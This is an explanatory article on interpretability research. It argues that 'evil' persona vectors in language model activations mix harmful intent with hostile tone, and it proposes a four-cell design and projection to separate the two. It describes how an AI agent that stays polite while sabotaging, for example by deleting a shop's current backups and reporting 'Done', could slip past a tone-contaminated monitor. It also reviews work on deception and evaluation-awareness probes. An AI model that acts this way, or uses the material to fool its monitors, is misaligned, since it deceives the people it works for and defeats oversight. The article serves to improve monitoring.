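# Separating harmful intent from hostile tone in language model activations

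## How a direction for malice can pick up rude wording

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions among these numbers. For example, as a text gets happier or more formal, the activations shift in a particular direction. Safety researchers would like to find such a direction for malice, so that they could monitor a model for bad intentions even when its output looked harmless.

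Researchers usually find a direction for a property by comparing a model's activations on texts that have the property with its activations on texts that lack it. Malicious texts also tend to be rude, menacing or melodramatic, so a direction labeled "evil" may respond partly to wording.

### Directions in activation space

Most language models are stacks of layers. For every token, the model holds a list of numbers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the list has 4,096 entries. The list for "bank" in "the river bank" starts out representing the word alone, and later layers add information from "river". By the middle layers, the numbers differ from those for a bank that lends money. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers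 talk about directions.

The simplest way to get a direction is to take a difference of means, which is the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes a well-controlled case with 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The chef, the grammar and the length are the same in both sentences, so they cancel. The remaining difference is related to happiness, or at least to the words "happy" and "sad".

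Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality directions, reports 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable" and −0.714 between "calm" and "careless", although the first pair are not synonyms and the second are not antonyms. The study attributes these values to stereotypes in the training text, so a direction for one trait can also capture other traits that the text associates with it.

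A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A researcher might train one on activations from true and false statements and then use it as a lie detector. The probe will learn whatever separates the two sets, so if all the false statements were about geography and the true ones were not, it could learn to detect geography instead of falsehood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight linear probes for truth, lying and deception, which differed most in the composition of their training data.

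Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream, giving *h* + α*v*, where *h* is the current activation, *v* the direction and α the strength. Adding the happy-minus-sad direction should make a description of an ordinary Monday more cheerful, and subtracting it should make it gloomier. If α is too large, it ruins the text. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that coherence could collapse while scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed.

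A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Each direction is called a sparse-autoencoder feature, and one feature might respond to sarcasm while another responds to fictional villains. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

### Building the "evil" vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) presents an automated method that uses the difference of means to produce a vector for a character trait, called a persona vector. The paper concentrates on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and the tendency to make up facts.

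The method starts from a description of the trait. Izawa and colleagues reprint the description of "evil", which includes seeking to "harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans out of malice and hatred" and taking satisfaction in human pain.

Given the description, another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes five opposed pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In one pair, the evil prompt instructs the model to prioritise cruelty, and the other instructs it to be kind and helpful. Claude also writes 40 neutral questions, according to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of the method. Half are used to extract the vector and the rest to test it.

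The model under study then answers each of the twenty extraction questions ten times under each prompt. With five evil prompts and five opposing ones, this produces a thousand answers of each kind. When the question is how to treat animals, a sample answer under an evil prompt is "They should suffer and die", and one under an opposing prompt is "We should treat them with kindness".

Models sometimes refuse to give evil answers, and including those refusals in the evil set would dilute its average. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, therefore scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the method keeps only answers whose scores match their intended set. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models, which have not yet had chat training. They kept only answers that scored above 50 for both the intended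 persona and coherence.

The last step is the subtraction. The researchers average the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each surviving answer, then over all the answers on a side, and compute

*v*(evil) = average over evil answers − average over good answers

at a given layer. In later steering work on the two models that Chen and colleagues studied, Izawa and colleagues added the evil vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

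When Anthropic steered models with the vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts. The vector was also active just before a model gave an evil answer, so it might be useful for monitoring. It helped predict which training data would worsen a model's character. Emergent misalignment partly motivated this last use. It is broad misconduct that appears after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code. The model may then give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

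### What the subtraction leaves in

An average over evil answers contains the trait and anything else those answers share, such as a language or a sentence structure. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* makes this point and adds that subtracting the opposite set removes the shared features, which is true only of features that both sets share. Subtraction removes English because the good answers are also in English, but it leaves the menacing tone, which the good answers lack.

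The prompts used to find the malice direction almost guarantee that it will pick up rude wording. One reads "Show malice in your answers", and another tells the model to show hatred toward humanity. Both call for an open display of malice, whereas someone who means to defraud a friend hides it and acts charming. The opposing prompts call for displays of compassion, care and respect, so the two sets differ in warmth, vocabulary and theatrical manner as well as in aim. The sets are not matched to keep everything except intent the same, so subtracting one set's activations from the other's combines all these differences without showing which is which.

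The filter probably makes this worse. The judge's instructions mention satisfaction at human pain as something an evil answer may express. The judge sees only the question and the answer, so it has little evidence that a courteous answer hides a harm. In checks that Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran on a similar judge, two human raters agreed with it on 93% and 97% of 30 "evil" comparisons, but each comparison paired an answer that scored above 70 with one that scored below 20. Polite but harmful answers are likely to score between those thresholds or among the low scorers.

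The recipe's definition of evil includes deception and manipulation, and some of the material is understated. In one example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, about a neighbour's lost wallet, the evil advice is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. But the procedure does not balance understated answers against lurid ones.

Difference-of-means vectors have this weakness in general. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined a task in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another. When the model's failures fall mostly in one class, a vector built by contrasting successes with failures will capture a preference for one answer label. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis instead did not fix the problem. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) decomposed a vector for "unsafe" and found that it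 contained directions for rejection.

The informal complaint about the evil vector is that it makes models talk like stage villains, whereas real wrongdoers mostly talk like everyone else, perhaps with more sanctimony. The published samples support this to a degree. Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave a steered model the opening of a story in which a person discovers a flaw in a system. An ordinary criminal would sell the flaw, but the person in the continuation longs to "wreak havoc on the entire world" and is one button away from absolute power.

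Some of the melodrama may come from strong steering itself, whatever the direction. Anthropic has also studied an "Assistant axis", a direction that separates the helpful assistant from other characters a model can play. When researchers steered models far enough away from the assistant, the models sometimes wrote in a theatrical, mystical style regardless of the prompt. So a melodramatic transcript is weak evidence about what the evil vector contains.

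Comparing vectors gives better evidence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed several traits through the training of one model, OLMo-3-7B. They found that the vectors for "evil" and "impolite" evolved in parallel and suggested that the two representations may be intertwined. But later fine-tuning on example answers, which are polite, reduced the effect of steering toward impoliteness and not toward evil. The effect of the evil vector fell only after preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. If both vectors tracked only rudeness, their effects should have fallen together.

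The same study extracted "evil" vectors from different kinds of text. One version used menacing character descriptions (a man of "quiet malice" and "chillingly clear intent"). Another used short stories, with instructions to write the sample stories in a matter-of-fact tone without dramatic phrasing. The two vectors steered the model toward evil about equally well, by 12.8 and 12.2 points on average, which suggests that an evil vector can work without lurid prose. But the cosine similarity between them was below 0.5, so much of each vector depends on the kind of text it came from. It is unclear how much of that dependence is due to tone, because stories and character descriptions also differ in many other ways.

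Izawa and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In each model, they found three heads in a single layer that contributed strongly to every persona they tried, including "evil", "humorous" and "passionate". They named these Style Modulation Heads. If the evil vector gets much of its content from heads that also produce humor and passion, a large part of it is plausibly stylistic. But these heads might carry something like which character is speaking, and a character has aims as well as a manner. Izawa and colleagues concluded from the side effects of steering toward harmful traits that harmful responses are more than stylistic artifacts.

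The evil vector is probably a mixture of harmful intent and hostile tone, in proportions that the usual checks cannot determine. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their vectors with random ones and with vectors built after shuffling the labels of the answers, and their vectors had effects three to ten times as large. This shows that an arbitrary vector would not work as well, but it does not separate intent from tone, because shuffling the labels scrambles both.

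### Two errors for a monitor

Suppose a company uses the evil vector as an alarm. At each step it computes the projection of the model's activations onto the vector, meaning how far they extend in that direction, and alerts a human when the projection passes a threshold. If the vector also captures tone, the alarm will fail in two ways.

A malice direction that has picked up rude wording will miss sabotage by a polite agent. For example, an AI agent might thank the user warmly, confirm the backup schedule and then switch the backups off. Its polite wording lowers the projection onto the direction, even though the projection should be high.

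The evil vector will also flag blunt but helpful responses. A model that tells a programmer "this is garbage, it will lose your customers' data, delete it" has given useful advice, but its harshness raises the projection onto the vector. Deception probes have a related fault. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two existing probes on texts with no intent to deceive, including sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers given as a game, and lines recited by an actor or translated by a translator. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues warn that such probes may respond to villainous personas or negative sentiment. Because the probes were built to detect deception, the result does not give an error rate for the evil vector, but the kind of mistake is the same.

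Missing a polite saboteur is more dangerous than flagging a rude but harmless agent. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, whereas an agent that wants to avoid notice has good reason to be polite. Anthropic's own monitoring test would not have exposed a direction's failure to separate malice from menace. Its system prompts ranged from discouraging evil to encouraging it, and menace presumably rose along with malice, so a direction that tracked menace alone might well have passed. People who screen training data with the vector face the same risk, because profane but harmless data could look dangerous and courteous bad advice could look safe. This is one reason to study models fine-tuned on each kind of data.

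Moving the threshold does not help, because a lower one catches more saboteurs but flags more blunt helpers, and a higher one flags fewer blunt helpers but misses more saboteurs. The remedy has to start with the texts. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to verify that incidental features do not confound their contrasts. The four-cell design does this for tone by adding courteous harm and rude help, the two combinations that the evil recipe includes only by chance.

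## What tone, harm, intent and disposition mean

Sorting a text into one of the four cells takes two decisions, whether it is rude and whether it is harmful, and neither should depend on the other. Everyday words make this hard, because a word like "nasty" can describe a sneer, a skin burn or a plan to ruin somebody.

### Definitions

Suppose a financial adviser writes to a retired client, "Wonderful news! I have found a safe home for your savings." The adviser owns the account he is recommending and plans to empty it.

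Tone is the manner of an utterance, such as courteous, blunt, hostile or profane. In *Pejorative Tone*, Lepore and Stone borrow an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege: "dog" and "cur" have the same meaning, but a speaker who says "cur" disparages the animal. Lepore and Stone argue that tone is a catchall for many different effects. "Bloom" and "blossom" also differ in tone, though neither is offensive. If they are right, a model may have no single direction for tone, and a study that varies only swearing does not test other kinds of tone.

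Valence is how positive or negative something is, and the words of a text can differ in valence from the events they describe. "The tumour is gone and the pain has stopped" uses negative words for a happy event, while "the dam gave way at noon" uses neutral words for a terrible one. Neither sentence is rude. The adviser's message is positive in both respects, since its words are cheerful and the situation they describe would be good if it were real.

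A harmful outcome leaves somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been. It depends on what happens after the message. If the bank stops the transfer, the client loses nothing, but the adviser's intent is still harmful. An agent has harmful intent when it is trying to harm someone, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else. The adviser may be fond of his client and want her savings only to buy a boat. He need not feel any of the malice and hatred in Anthropic's description of "evil".

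An agent that foresees harm and doesn't care, like a factory owner who ignores a worn brake, is a borderline case under this definition. A study can count such recklessness as harmful or leave it out, but it should apply the same rule to hostile and non-hostile text.

Researchers can say that a neural network is "trying" to do something without deciding whether it has a mind. A coding agent is trying to switch off the backups if, for example, it looks for another way when its first attempt fails. Experiments on written texts are usually simpler, because whoever writes the text decides what the speaker intends.

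A disposition is a tendency to act with a certain kind of intent across situations. An adviser who steals once, under blackmail, may not have a disposition to steal, but one who steals whenever he can has it even when he has no opportunity. A single text can therefore show an intent, but it takes many texts on different subjects to show a disposition. Manners can also persist across situations, and a person may be gruff everywhere without wishing anyone ill.

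### Whose intent

"Harmful intent" can refer to the intent of a character, the assistant or the user, and studying each requires different texts. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a scene in which a poisoner explains her method. The poisoner wants her husband dead. The assistant's aim, as far as anyone can tell, is to write a good scene. The user may be a novelist or may want to poison their own husband.

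To study the user's intent, a researcher varies the user's goal and records activations before the assistant replies. One user might ask how to unlock their own phone and another how to unlock an ex-partner's. To study the assistant's intent, the researcher keeps the request the same and varies the reply. For example, the user asks for a code review, and the assistant fixes a flaw in one version and adds a back door in the other. To study a character's intent, the researcher varies only the character's aims, while the user remains an honest novelist and the assistant an honest writer.

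The evil recipe does not separate the assistant's intent from the intent of a character it plays, because a malicious assistant and an obedient one playing a malicious character could give the same cruel answer to its prompts. The deception probes that Gupta and colleagues tested made a related mistake when they flagged an actor's lines. A sabotage alarm has to detect the assistant's intent, and a misuse filter has to detect the user's. A direction for the character's intent would mostly be useful for identifying fiction.

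### Hard cases

The definitions give the following verdicts on six awkward examples.

| Case | Tone | Outcome | Assistant's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lie: "Your wedding speech was lovely" | Warm | Slight or none | Benign, though deceptive |
| Harsh, correct warning: "Mixing those cleaners is a damn stupid idea, the gas can kill you" | Rude | Prevents harm | Benign |
| Honest mistake: telling a patient on blood thinners that ibuprofen is safe | Courteous | Harmful | Benign |
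| Sarcasm: "Brilliant, another password on a sticky note" | Hostile, in positive words | Usually slight | Either |
| Friendly reply that hides a planted bug | Warm | Harmful if the code runs | Harmful |
| Villain's speech, written on request | Menacing | None | Benign, though the character's is harmful |

The planted bug and the harsh warning separate tone from intent best, because the assistant could deliver the same bug curtly or give the same warning politely. But the warning also describes a possible death. If the polite benign texts are all about holiday plans, comparing them with the warning will mix the effect of rudeness with the effect of a dangerous situation. The polite benign texts should therefore include some warnings about poisonous gas.

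The honest mistake would cause harm without any intent to harm. An assistant that wanted to hurt the patient could write the same sentence about ibuprofen, so the surrounding text has to establish what the assistant knew. Similarly, the bug counts as planted only if the assistant put it there on purpose. A researcher who labels texts by the damage they would do will therefore put honest mistakes and deliberate harm in the same category.

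White lies show that deception and harm are different properties. If the harmful set is mostly lies and the benign set is true statements, the resulting direction could represent dishonesty and also respond to insincere compliments about wedding speeches. Sarcasm helps separate the valence of the words from the tone, because it combines pleasant words with an unpleasant manner. It is less useful for intent, since the sticky-note remark could be affectionate teasing between colleagues or an attempt to humiliate someone. The villain's speech separates the character from the assistant, and it belongs in the rude harmful cell only if the study is about characters.

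### When the tone is the act

Hostile tone is hard to separate from intent in some cases because the hostility is part of what the speaker is doing. One way to find these cases is to rewrite the text in the opposite tone while keeping the facts and the speaker's aim the same.

A threat is still a threat when it is reworded politely. "Pay by Friday or your wife sees the photographs" can become "I'd be so grateful for the money by Friday, and I do hope your wife never has to see those photographs", and both are blackmail. The words alone don't settle whether something is a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A threat is therefore an act, which can be courteous or rude, and a study can use both versions as harmful texts. Threats make poor examples of benign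 rudeness, though, because even one with a good aim, such as "stop hitting him or I'll call the police", works by frightening someone.

An insult meant to wound uses harsh words in order to hurt, so a version with no wish to hurt is a contradiction. *On Insults* (Daly, 2018) defines insults more broadly, as expressions of a lack of due regard, and allows for unintended ones. A programmer who says "a child could have fixed this" while fixing it may have insulted a colleague without meaning to. That remark can go in the rude benign cell, though hurt feelings are a small harm.

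Swearing is easier to separate from harm than slurs are. Lepore and Stone point out that adults who know each other well can drop the ban on profanity as a sign of honesty. On their account, however, a slur offends even inside quotation marks, so a careful study would leave slurs out.

It is therefore fairly easy to separate bluntness and undirected swearing from harmful intent, but hard to separate menace and contempt from it. Menace and contempt are also the tones most likely to have contaminated the evil vector. A study could show that the vector doesn't respond to swearing and still leave open whether it responds to menace. Examples from fiction and play partly help. A haunted-house guide who growls at paying visitors is menacing but means them no harm. However, the guide is playing a character who does mean harm, so the vector could be responding to the character's intent rather than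 the guide's tone.

### Crossing the factors in psychology

Psychologists ran into a similar problem decades ago with words for dispositions, such as "friendly" and "honest". Calling someone "cautious" usually implies approval, while "rash" implies disapproval. A rating on a scale from cautious to rash therefore reflects both how readily a person acts and how much the rater approves of them, and the rating alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

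Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, describe the solution that Dean Peabody, a psychologist, introduced in 1967. He chose sets of four words that crossed approval with description:

| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Cautious | Timid |
| Goes ahead | Bold | Rash |

Bold and rash, taken together, are about as approving as cautious and timid, so the difference between the two pairs is descriptive. Thrifty, stingy, generous and extravagant form another such set. Peabody then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why some ratings rise and fall together. Two descriptive dimensions kept appearing, one from tight (thrifty, stingy) to loose (generous, extravagant) and the other from assertive to unassertive.

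Peabody's follow-up, *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), explains that the 1967 study omitted words for which he could not separate approval from description. These included words for achievement and affiliation, and affiliation covers much of what people mean by friendliness. When Peabody added words of these kinds, he found three large descriptive dimensions. Leaving out wounding insults similarly limits the results to the material that remains.

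The four-cell design also differs from Peabody's because he crossed approval with something neutral, whereas people disapprove of both rudeness and harm. General approval is therefore highest for courteous benign conduct and lowest for rude harmful conduct. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, show how the choice of examples can inflate such a dimension. They had 126 students rate people they knew on 57 scales. A factor typified by the warm-cold scale accounted for 13% of the variation among people the students liked and 11% among people they disliked. When the researchers pooled the two groups, the figure rose to 23%. The evil recipe also compares extremes, so it resembles the pooled sample. Probing studies would need to test whether models also lump different kinds of "good" together.

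A later, influential theory in psychology held that people judge each other on two dimensions, warmth and competence, with warmth covering both sociability and trustworthiness. Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014) challenged this in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation* by measuring moral character and warmth separately. In a later review, Goodwin (2015) gives the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein as an example of a principled but severe man, and L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, as an example of a charming man of doubtful character.

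Goodwin and colleagues asked people how useful each of 170 traits would be for judging someone's morality and, separately, their warmth. On a nine-point scale, a group of traits including honesty, fairness and loyalty averaged 7.64 for morality and 5.50 for warmth. A group including funny, playful and easygoing averaged 5.15 for morality and 7.32 for warmth. A third group, including kind and helpful, scored high on both, at 7.30 and 7.47. The traits in the evil recipe's "kind and helpful" prompt are therefore ones that people find about equally useful for judging morality and warmth.

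The researchers then varied moral and warm traits independently in descriptions of people in 12 roles, such as a surgeon, a judge and a store cashier. Moral traits influenced readers' overall impressions more than warm traits did in nine roles, and about equally in the other three. The team also had raters score the information in 235 newspaper obituaries. Moral character explained more than two and a half times as much of readers' impressions as warmth did, though each explained something that the other did not.

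*When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, 2016) tested whether morality and sociability are separate dimensions. In two samples, of 507 and 414 people, participants rated acquaintances on 18 traits. Two factors fitted the ratings poorly, and three (morality, sociability and competence) fitted much better. The correlation between morality and sociability averaged 0.30 in the first sample and 0.26 in the second. Morality correlated more strongly with competence, at 0.53 and 0.56. Judgments of character can be wrong, but these ratings show that people can judge friendliness and goodness separately.

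Landy and colleagues also tested combinations of moral and sociable traits. They gave 99 students pairs of adjectives, such as "honest" with "cold" or "dishonest" with "friendly", and asked for an overall impression of each person. Sociable traits improved impressions of moral people by 1.97 standard deviations and of immoral people by 1.12. In a second experiment, 640 people read short stories about characters with good or bad goals. Sociable traits improved impressions of the characters with good goals by 1.03 standard deviations and of those with bad goals by 0.40. The effects of two distinct properties may therefore not simply add up, and a study of models should check for this.

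The benefit may be smaller because a friendly wrongdoer can recruit accomplices more easily, which is roughly how Landy and colleagues explain it. Other virtues can count against a bad person. Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues (2014), in *When a virtue is not a virtue*, found that calling a terrorist "dedicated" made him seem worse, while calling him "kind" made him seem better.

Charm also affects people's moral judgments. Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022), in *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, had 653 people make facial expressions at an actress whom they believed to be on a live video call. She either copied the expressions or kept her face still. Participants then read a supervisor's report on her, and in one version she had altered a job sheet to hide her lateness. After reading this version, participants rated her moral character 3.59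 on a seven-point scale if she had copied their expressions and 2.53 if she had not, although copying expressions has no bearing on whether someone falsifies records. Her conduct mattered more, with an overall gap of 2.42 points between the honest and dishonest versions, against 0.91 for mimicry. If human raters are this easy to sway, a study that uses their impressions to label intent may end up with labels that partly reflect tone. It would be safer to decide the speaker's aim before writing the text.

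### Tone as evidence of intent

One objection to separating tone from intent is that tone is evidence of intent, since people who wish others harm are often hostile to them. On this view, a malice direction that responds to hostile wording reflects good evidence, and removing the tone discards information. Saucier and colleagues concede a similar point about personality ratings. Removing how desirable a trait is also removes "important substance, not just style", because an undesirable character is real and predicts behavior.

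Hostile tone plausibly correlates with harmful intent, but the two are different properties. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and that 60 of the harmful replies and 90 of the benign ones are rude. A rude reply then has a 40% chance of being harmful, compared with about 5% for a courteous one. Tone is strong evidence of harm in this invented sample, yet 40 harmful replies are courteous and 90 benign ones are rude. If the harmful agents became polite to avoid notice, the correlation would disappear without any change in their intent.

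The real correlation between tone and intent may also be weaker than people expect. *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation* reports that people who seemed warmer in a short online conversation did not go on to act more cooperatively. This is a single study of brief encounters, and seeming warm is broader than being polite. Research on rudeness at work also suggests that the correlation is weak. *Experienced Incivility in the Workplace*, a review of many studies, quotes a definition of incivility as having "ambiguous intent to harm" and cites an estimate that more than 70% of employees experience it. It seems unlikely that most of those incidents were attempts to hurt someone.

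The objection has some force against a monitor that uses a probe trained on equal numbers of courteous and rude harmful texts, because the probe learns to ignore tone even where tone would have been informative. A company that wants to use tone as evidence can measure it separately and decide how much weight to give it, which it can't do with a direction that already mixes tone with harm.

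## Filling the four cells and separating the two effects

Suppose it is December 2026 and a shop owner tells an AI agent, "The backup drive is full. Delete last year's backups and keep this year's." The agent lists the files with their dates, so it can tell the two years' backups apart. It then writes one of four replies, each containing a command that runs on the shop's server.

| | Benign | Harmful |
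|---|---|---|
| Courteous | CB: "Happy to help, and thanks for asking. Clearing the old backups now." *delete 2025* "Done." | CH: "Happy to help, and thanks for asking. Clearing the old backups now." *delete 2026* "Done." |
| Rude | RB: "What a damn mess this drive is. Clearing the old backups now." *delete 2025* "Done." | RH: "What a damn mess this drive is. Clearing the old backups now." *delete 2026* "Done." |

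Both harmful replies destroy the records the shop needs and lie about it. The rude benign reply still does what the owner asked.

A researcher feeds each version to a model, records the activations at one layer, and repeats this for hundreds of other requests. CB is the average activation over all the courteous benign replies, and CH, RB and RH are the averages for the other three kinds of reply. Because the researcher wrote the replies, the averages show how the model represents an agent's conduct, which may differ from how it represents its own plans.

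### Two effects and an interaction

The effect of intent on activations is CH − CB among the courteous replies and RH − RB among the rude ones. Tone cancels in both differences, because both replies in each have the same tone. The intent effect *I* is their average:

*I* = ½[(CH − CB) + (RH − RB)]

The tone effect *T* comes from comparing replies that have the same intent:

*T* = ½[(RB − CB) + (RH − CH)]

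The interaction *X* is half the difference between the effect of intent in rude replies and its effect in courteous ones:

*X* = ½[(RH − RB) − (CH − CB)]

All three are vectors with as many entries as the activations. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, traces these definitions to the statistician Frank Yates, who used them for experiments that combine two treatments. The effect of intent is *I* + *X* in rude replies and *I* − *X* in courteous ones. If *X* is close to zero, harmful intent shifts the activations in about the same way in both tones, and *I* describes that shift.

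The evil recipe compares something like RH with CB. Adding the two effects shows what that comparison measures:

*I* + *T* = ½[CH − CB + RH − RB + RB − CB + RH − CH] = ½[2RH − 2CB] = RH − CB

The usual contrast therefore measures the intent effect plus the whole tone effect. Collecting more pairs of the same kind estimates this sum more precisely but does not remove the tone effect. The contrast also cannot measure the interaction between intent and tone, which requires all four cells.

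It is tempting to fix this by comparing polite saboteurs with rude helpers. But subtracting *T* from *I* gives

*I* − *T* = ½[2CH − 2RB] = CH − RB

so the opposed pair contains just as much tone, with the sign reversed. A monitor built from it would treat good manners as a warning sign. Averaging the two contrasts does work, because (*I* + *T*) and (*I* − *T*) average to *I*.

The average has to give the four cells equal weight. In the invented sample from the previous section, 60% of the harmful replies and 10% of the benign ones were rude. If there is no interaction, subtracting the average benign reply from the average harmful one gives *I* + (0.6 − 0.1)*T*, which includes half the tone effect. A large collection of natural text can therefore contain many polite harmful replies and rude benign ones and still give a direction that mixes intent with tone.

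### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the courteous benign reply is at (0, 0). Rudeness adds 3 to the first number and harmful intent adds 1 to the second, with no interaction, so *T* = (3, 0) and *I* = (0, 1).

The usual contrast is then (3, 1), with length √10 ≈ 3.16. Its cosine similarity is 3/3.16 = 0.95 with the tone effect and 1/3.16 = 0.32 with the intent effect. Labelling it "malice" would be a mistake, because it is much closer to rudeness. The table gives each reply's score, meaning its projection onto each direction.

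| Reply | Activation | Score on RH − CB | Score on CH − RB | Score on *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous benign | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rude benign | (3, 0) | 2.85 | −2.85 | 0 |
| Courteous harmful | (0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Rude harmful | (3, 1) | 3.16 | −2.53 | 1 |

An alarm set at 1.5 on the usual contrast would stop the agent that swore and deleted the right files, but not the agent that thanked the owner and wiped this year's records. The opposed pair catches the polite saboteur but scores the rude one at −2.53, well below an agent that did nothing wrong. Only *I* ranks both saboteurs above both helpers.

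The usual contrast ranks the rude helper above the courteous saboteur only when tone moves the activations further than intent does, because the difference between their scores is proportional to (*T* − *I*)·(*T* + *I*), which equals |*T*|² − |*I*|². A quick way to test any existing malice direction is to score some rude help and some courteous harm and see which scores higher.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran this test on directions meant to detect correct answers. Models usually endorse their correct answers, so such a direction could instead track whether the model endorses the answer. Lu had four models answer maths questions and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its answer was right. Wrong answers that the model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected make it possible to separate correctness from endorsement.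 Lu built directions by subtracting the activations for incorrect answers from those for correct ones in one subject, and tested them in the other. In all eight tests, a wrong but endorsed answer was more likely than not to outscore a correct but rejected one, with probabilities from 0.567 to 0.874, where 0.5 is chance.

A large interaction causes a different problem because *I* averages the effect of intent over both tones and doesn't show how much it differs between them. Suppose harm adds 1.8 to the second number in rude replies and only 0.2 in courteous ones. The average is still 1, so *I* is still (0, 1), but the polite saboteur now scores 0.2 instead of 1. Here *X* is (0, 0.8), nearly as long as *I*. Researchers should therefore report the effect of intent in each tone as well as the average, especially since courteous harm is the most important case for monitoring.

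### Removing tone by projection

Intent and tone were at right angles in the worked example, but real directions may overlap. Suppose that harmful intent adds 1 to both numbers, so that *I* = (1, 1), while *T* is still (3, 0). The rude helper is at (3, 0) and the courteous saboteur is at (1, 1). Their scores on *I* are 2.12 and 1.41, so the rude helper looks more malicious even though the researcher balanced the cells.

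Projection fixes the ranking. It subtracts from *I* the part that lies along *T*:

*I*′ = *I* − (*I*·*T* / *T*·*T*)*T* = (1, 1) − (3/9)(3, 0) = (0, 1)

The rude helper now scores 0 and the courteous saboteur 1. Moving an activation along *T*, by any amount, no longer changes its score.

Overlap may help explain another of Lu's results. After separating the two effects, Lu found that the self-judgement direction worked across subjects, with probabilities of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction ranked the conflicting cases the wrong way round, at 0.167 to 0.441, and also did so within a single subject in seven of eight tests. A correctness effect that overlaps heavily with a larger self-judgement effect would produce this reversal. So filling the four cells does not guarantee a usable direction for the property of interest.

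Projection removes more of *I* when *I* and *T* overlap more. If ρ is their cosine similarity, projection keeps a share 1 − ρ² of the squared length of *I*, which is 91% when ρ is 0.3 but only 19% when ρ is 0.9. The overlap could come from a flaw in the texts, for example if the harmful replies happened to be a little curter than the benign ones. It could also be a real part of how the model represents harm. For example, a model might use one dimension for something like disregard for the user, which would rise both when an agent swears at her and when it wipes her records. Projection would remove the overlap in either case, and the vectors alone aren't enough to tell which case it is. It is therefore sensible to check the texts for leftover differences and to test both *I* and *I*′.

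Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, measured the damage in small artificial networks that represent 16 features with four numbers. In 30 of these networks, two features shared one axis and pointed in opposite directions. Removing one feature's direction lowered its detection from 0.853 to chance, as intended, but also raised the average error on the other feature from 0.0203 to 0.0457. When two directions overlap only partly, a slanted projection can delete one feature and leave the other intact. Samanta and colleagues prove that, if ρ is the overlap, this projection must stretch some activations by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 times when ρ is 0.9, and it also amplifies any noise in the stretched direction.

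A more ambitious goal is to remove every trace of tone, so that no classifier could recover it. When the texts are unbalanced, this can destroy other information too. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a toy example in which a word's identity almost determines whether it is singular or plural. The only projection that removes all information about number in that example also removes the word's identity. Likewise, if most of the rude texts in a sample are harmful, intent predicts tone, so erasing everything that predicts tone would erase intent. In a balanced set of four cells, intent doesn't predict tone.

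### Writing the texts

The arithmetic assumes that replies in different cells differ only in tone and intent. In the backup example, all four replies answer the same request, have the same number of words and use the same middle sentence. Texts from different sources are much harder to match this closely.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes that supposedly show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers had trained such probes on exam-style questions and ordinary chat, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing cells, ordinary user requests rewritten as exam questions and test items in conversational form. A probe trained only on the original two cells labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test items. After training on all four cells, it mislabelled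 7.2% of the rewritten requests and labelled every conversational test item correctly.

That is a large improvement, but the user requests in both formats came from one collection of chats, while the test items came from other collections. The new probe might therefore have learned to recognise subjects typical of the chats. Writing all four versions for every request rules this out.

Length also needs to be controlled. The exam questions in Devbunova's study had a median of 248 characters and the chat requests 113, so a probe could have separated them by length. Devbunova sorted the texts into 30 length bands and drew equal numbers of questions and requests from each band, which left 1,076 of each.

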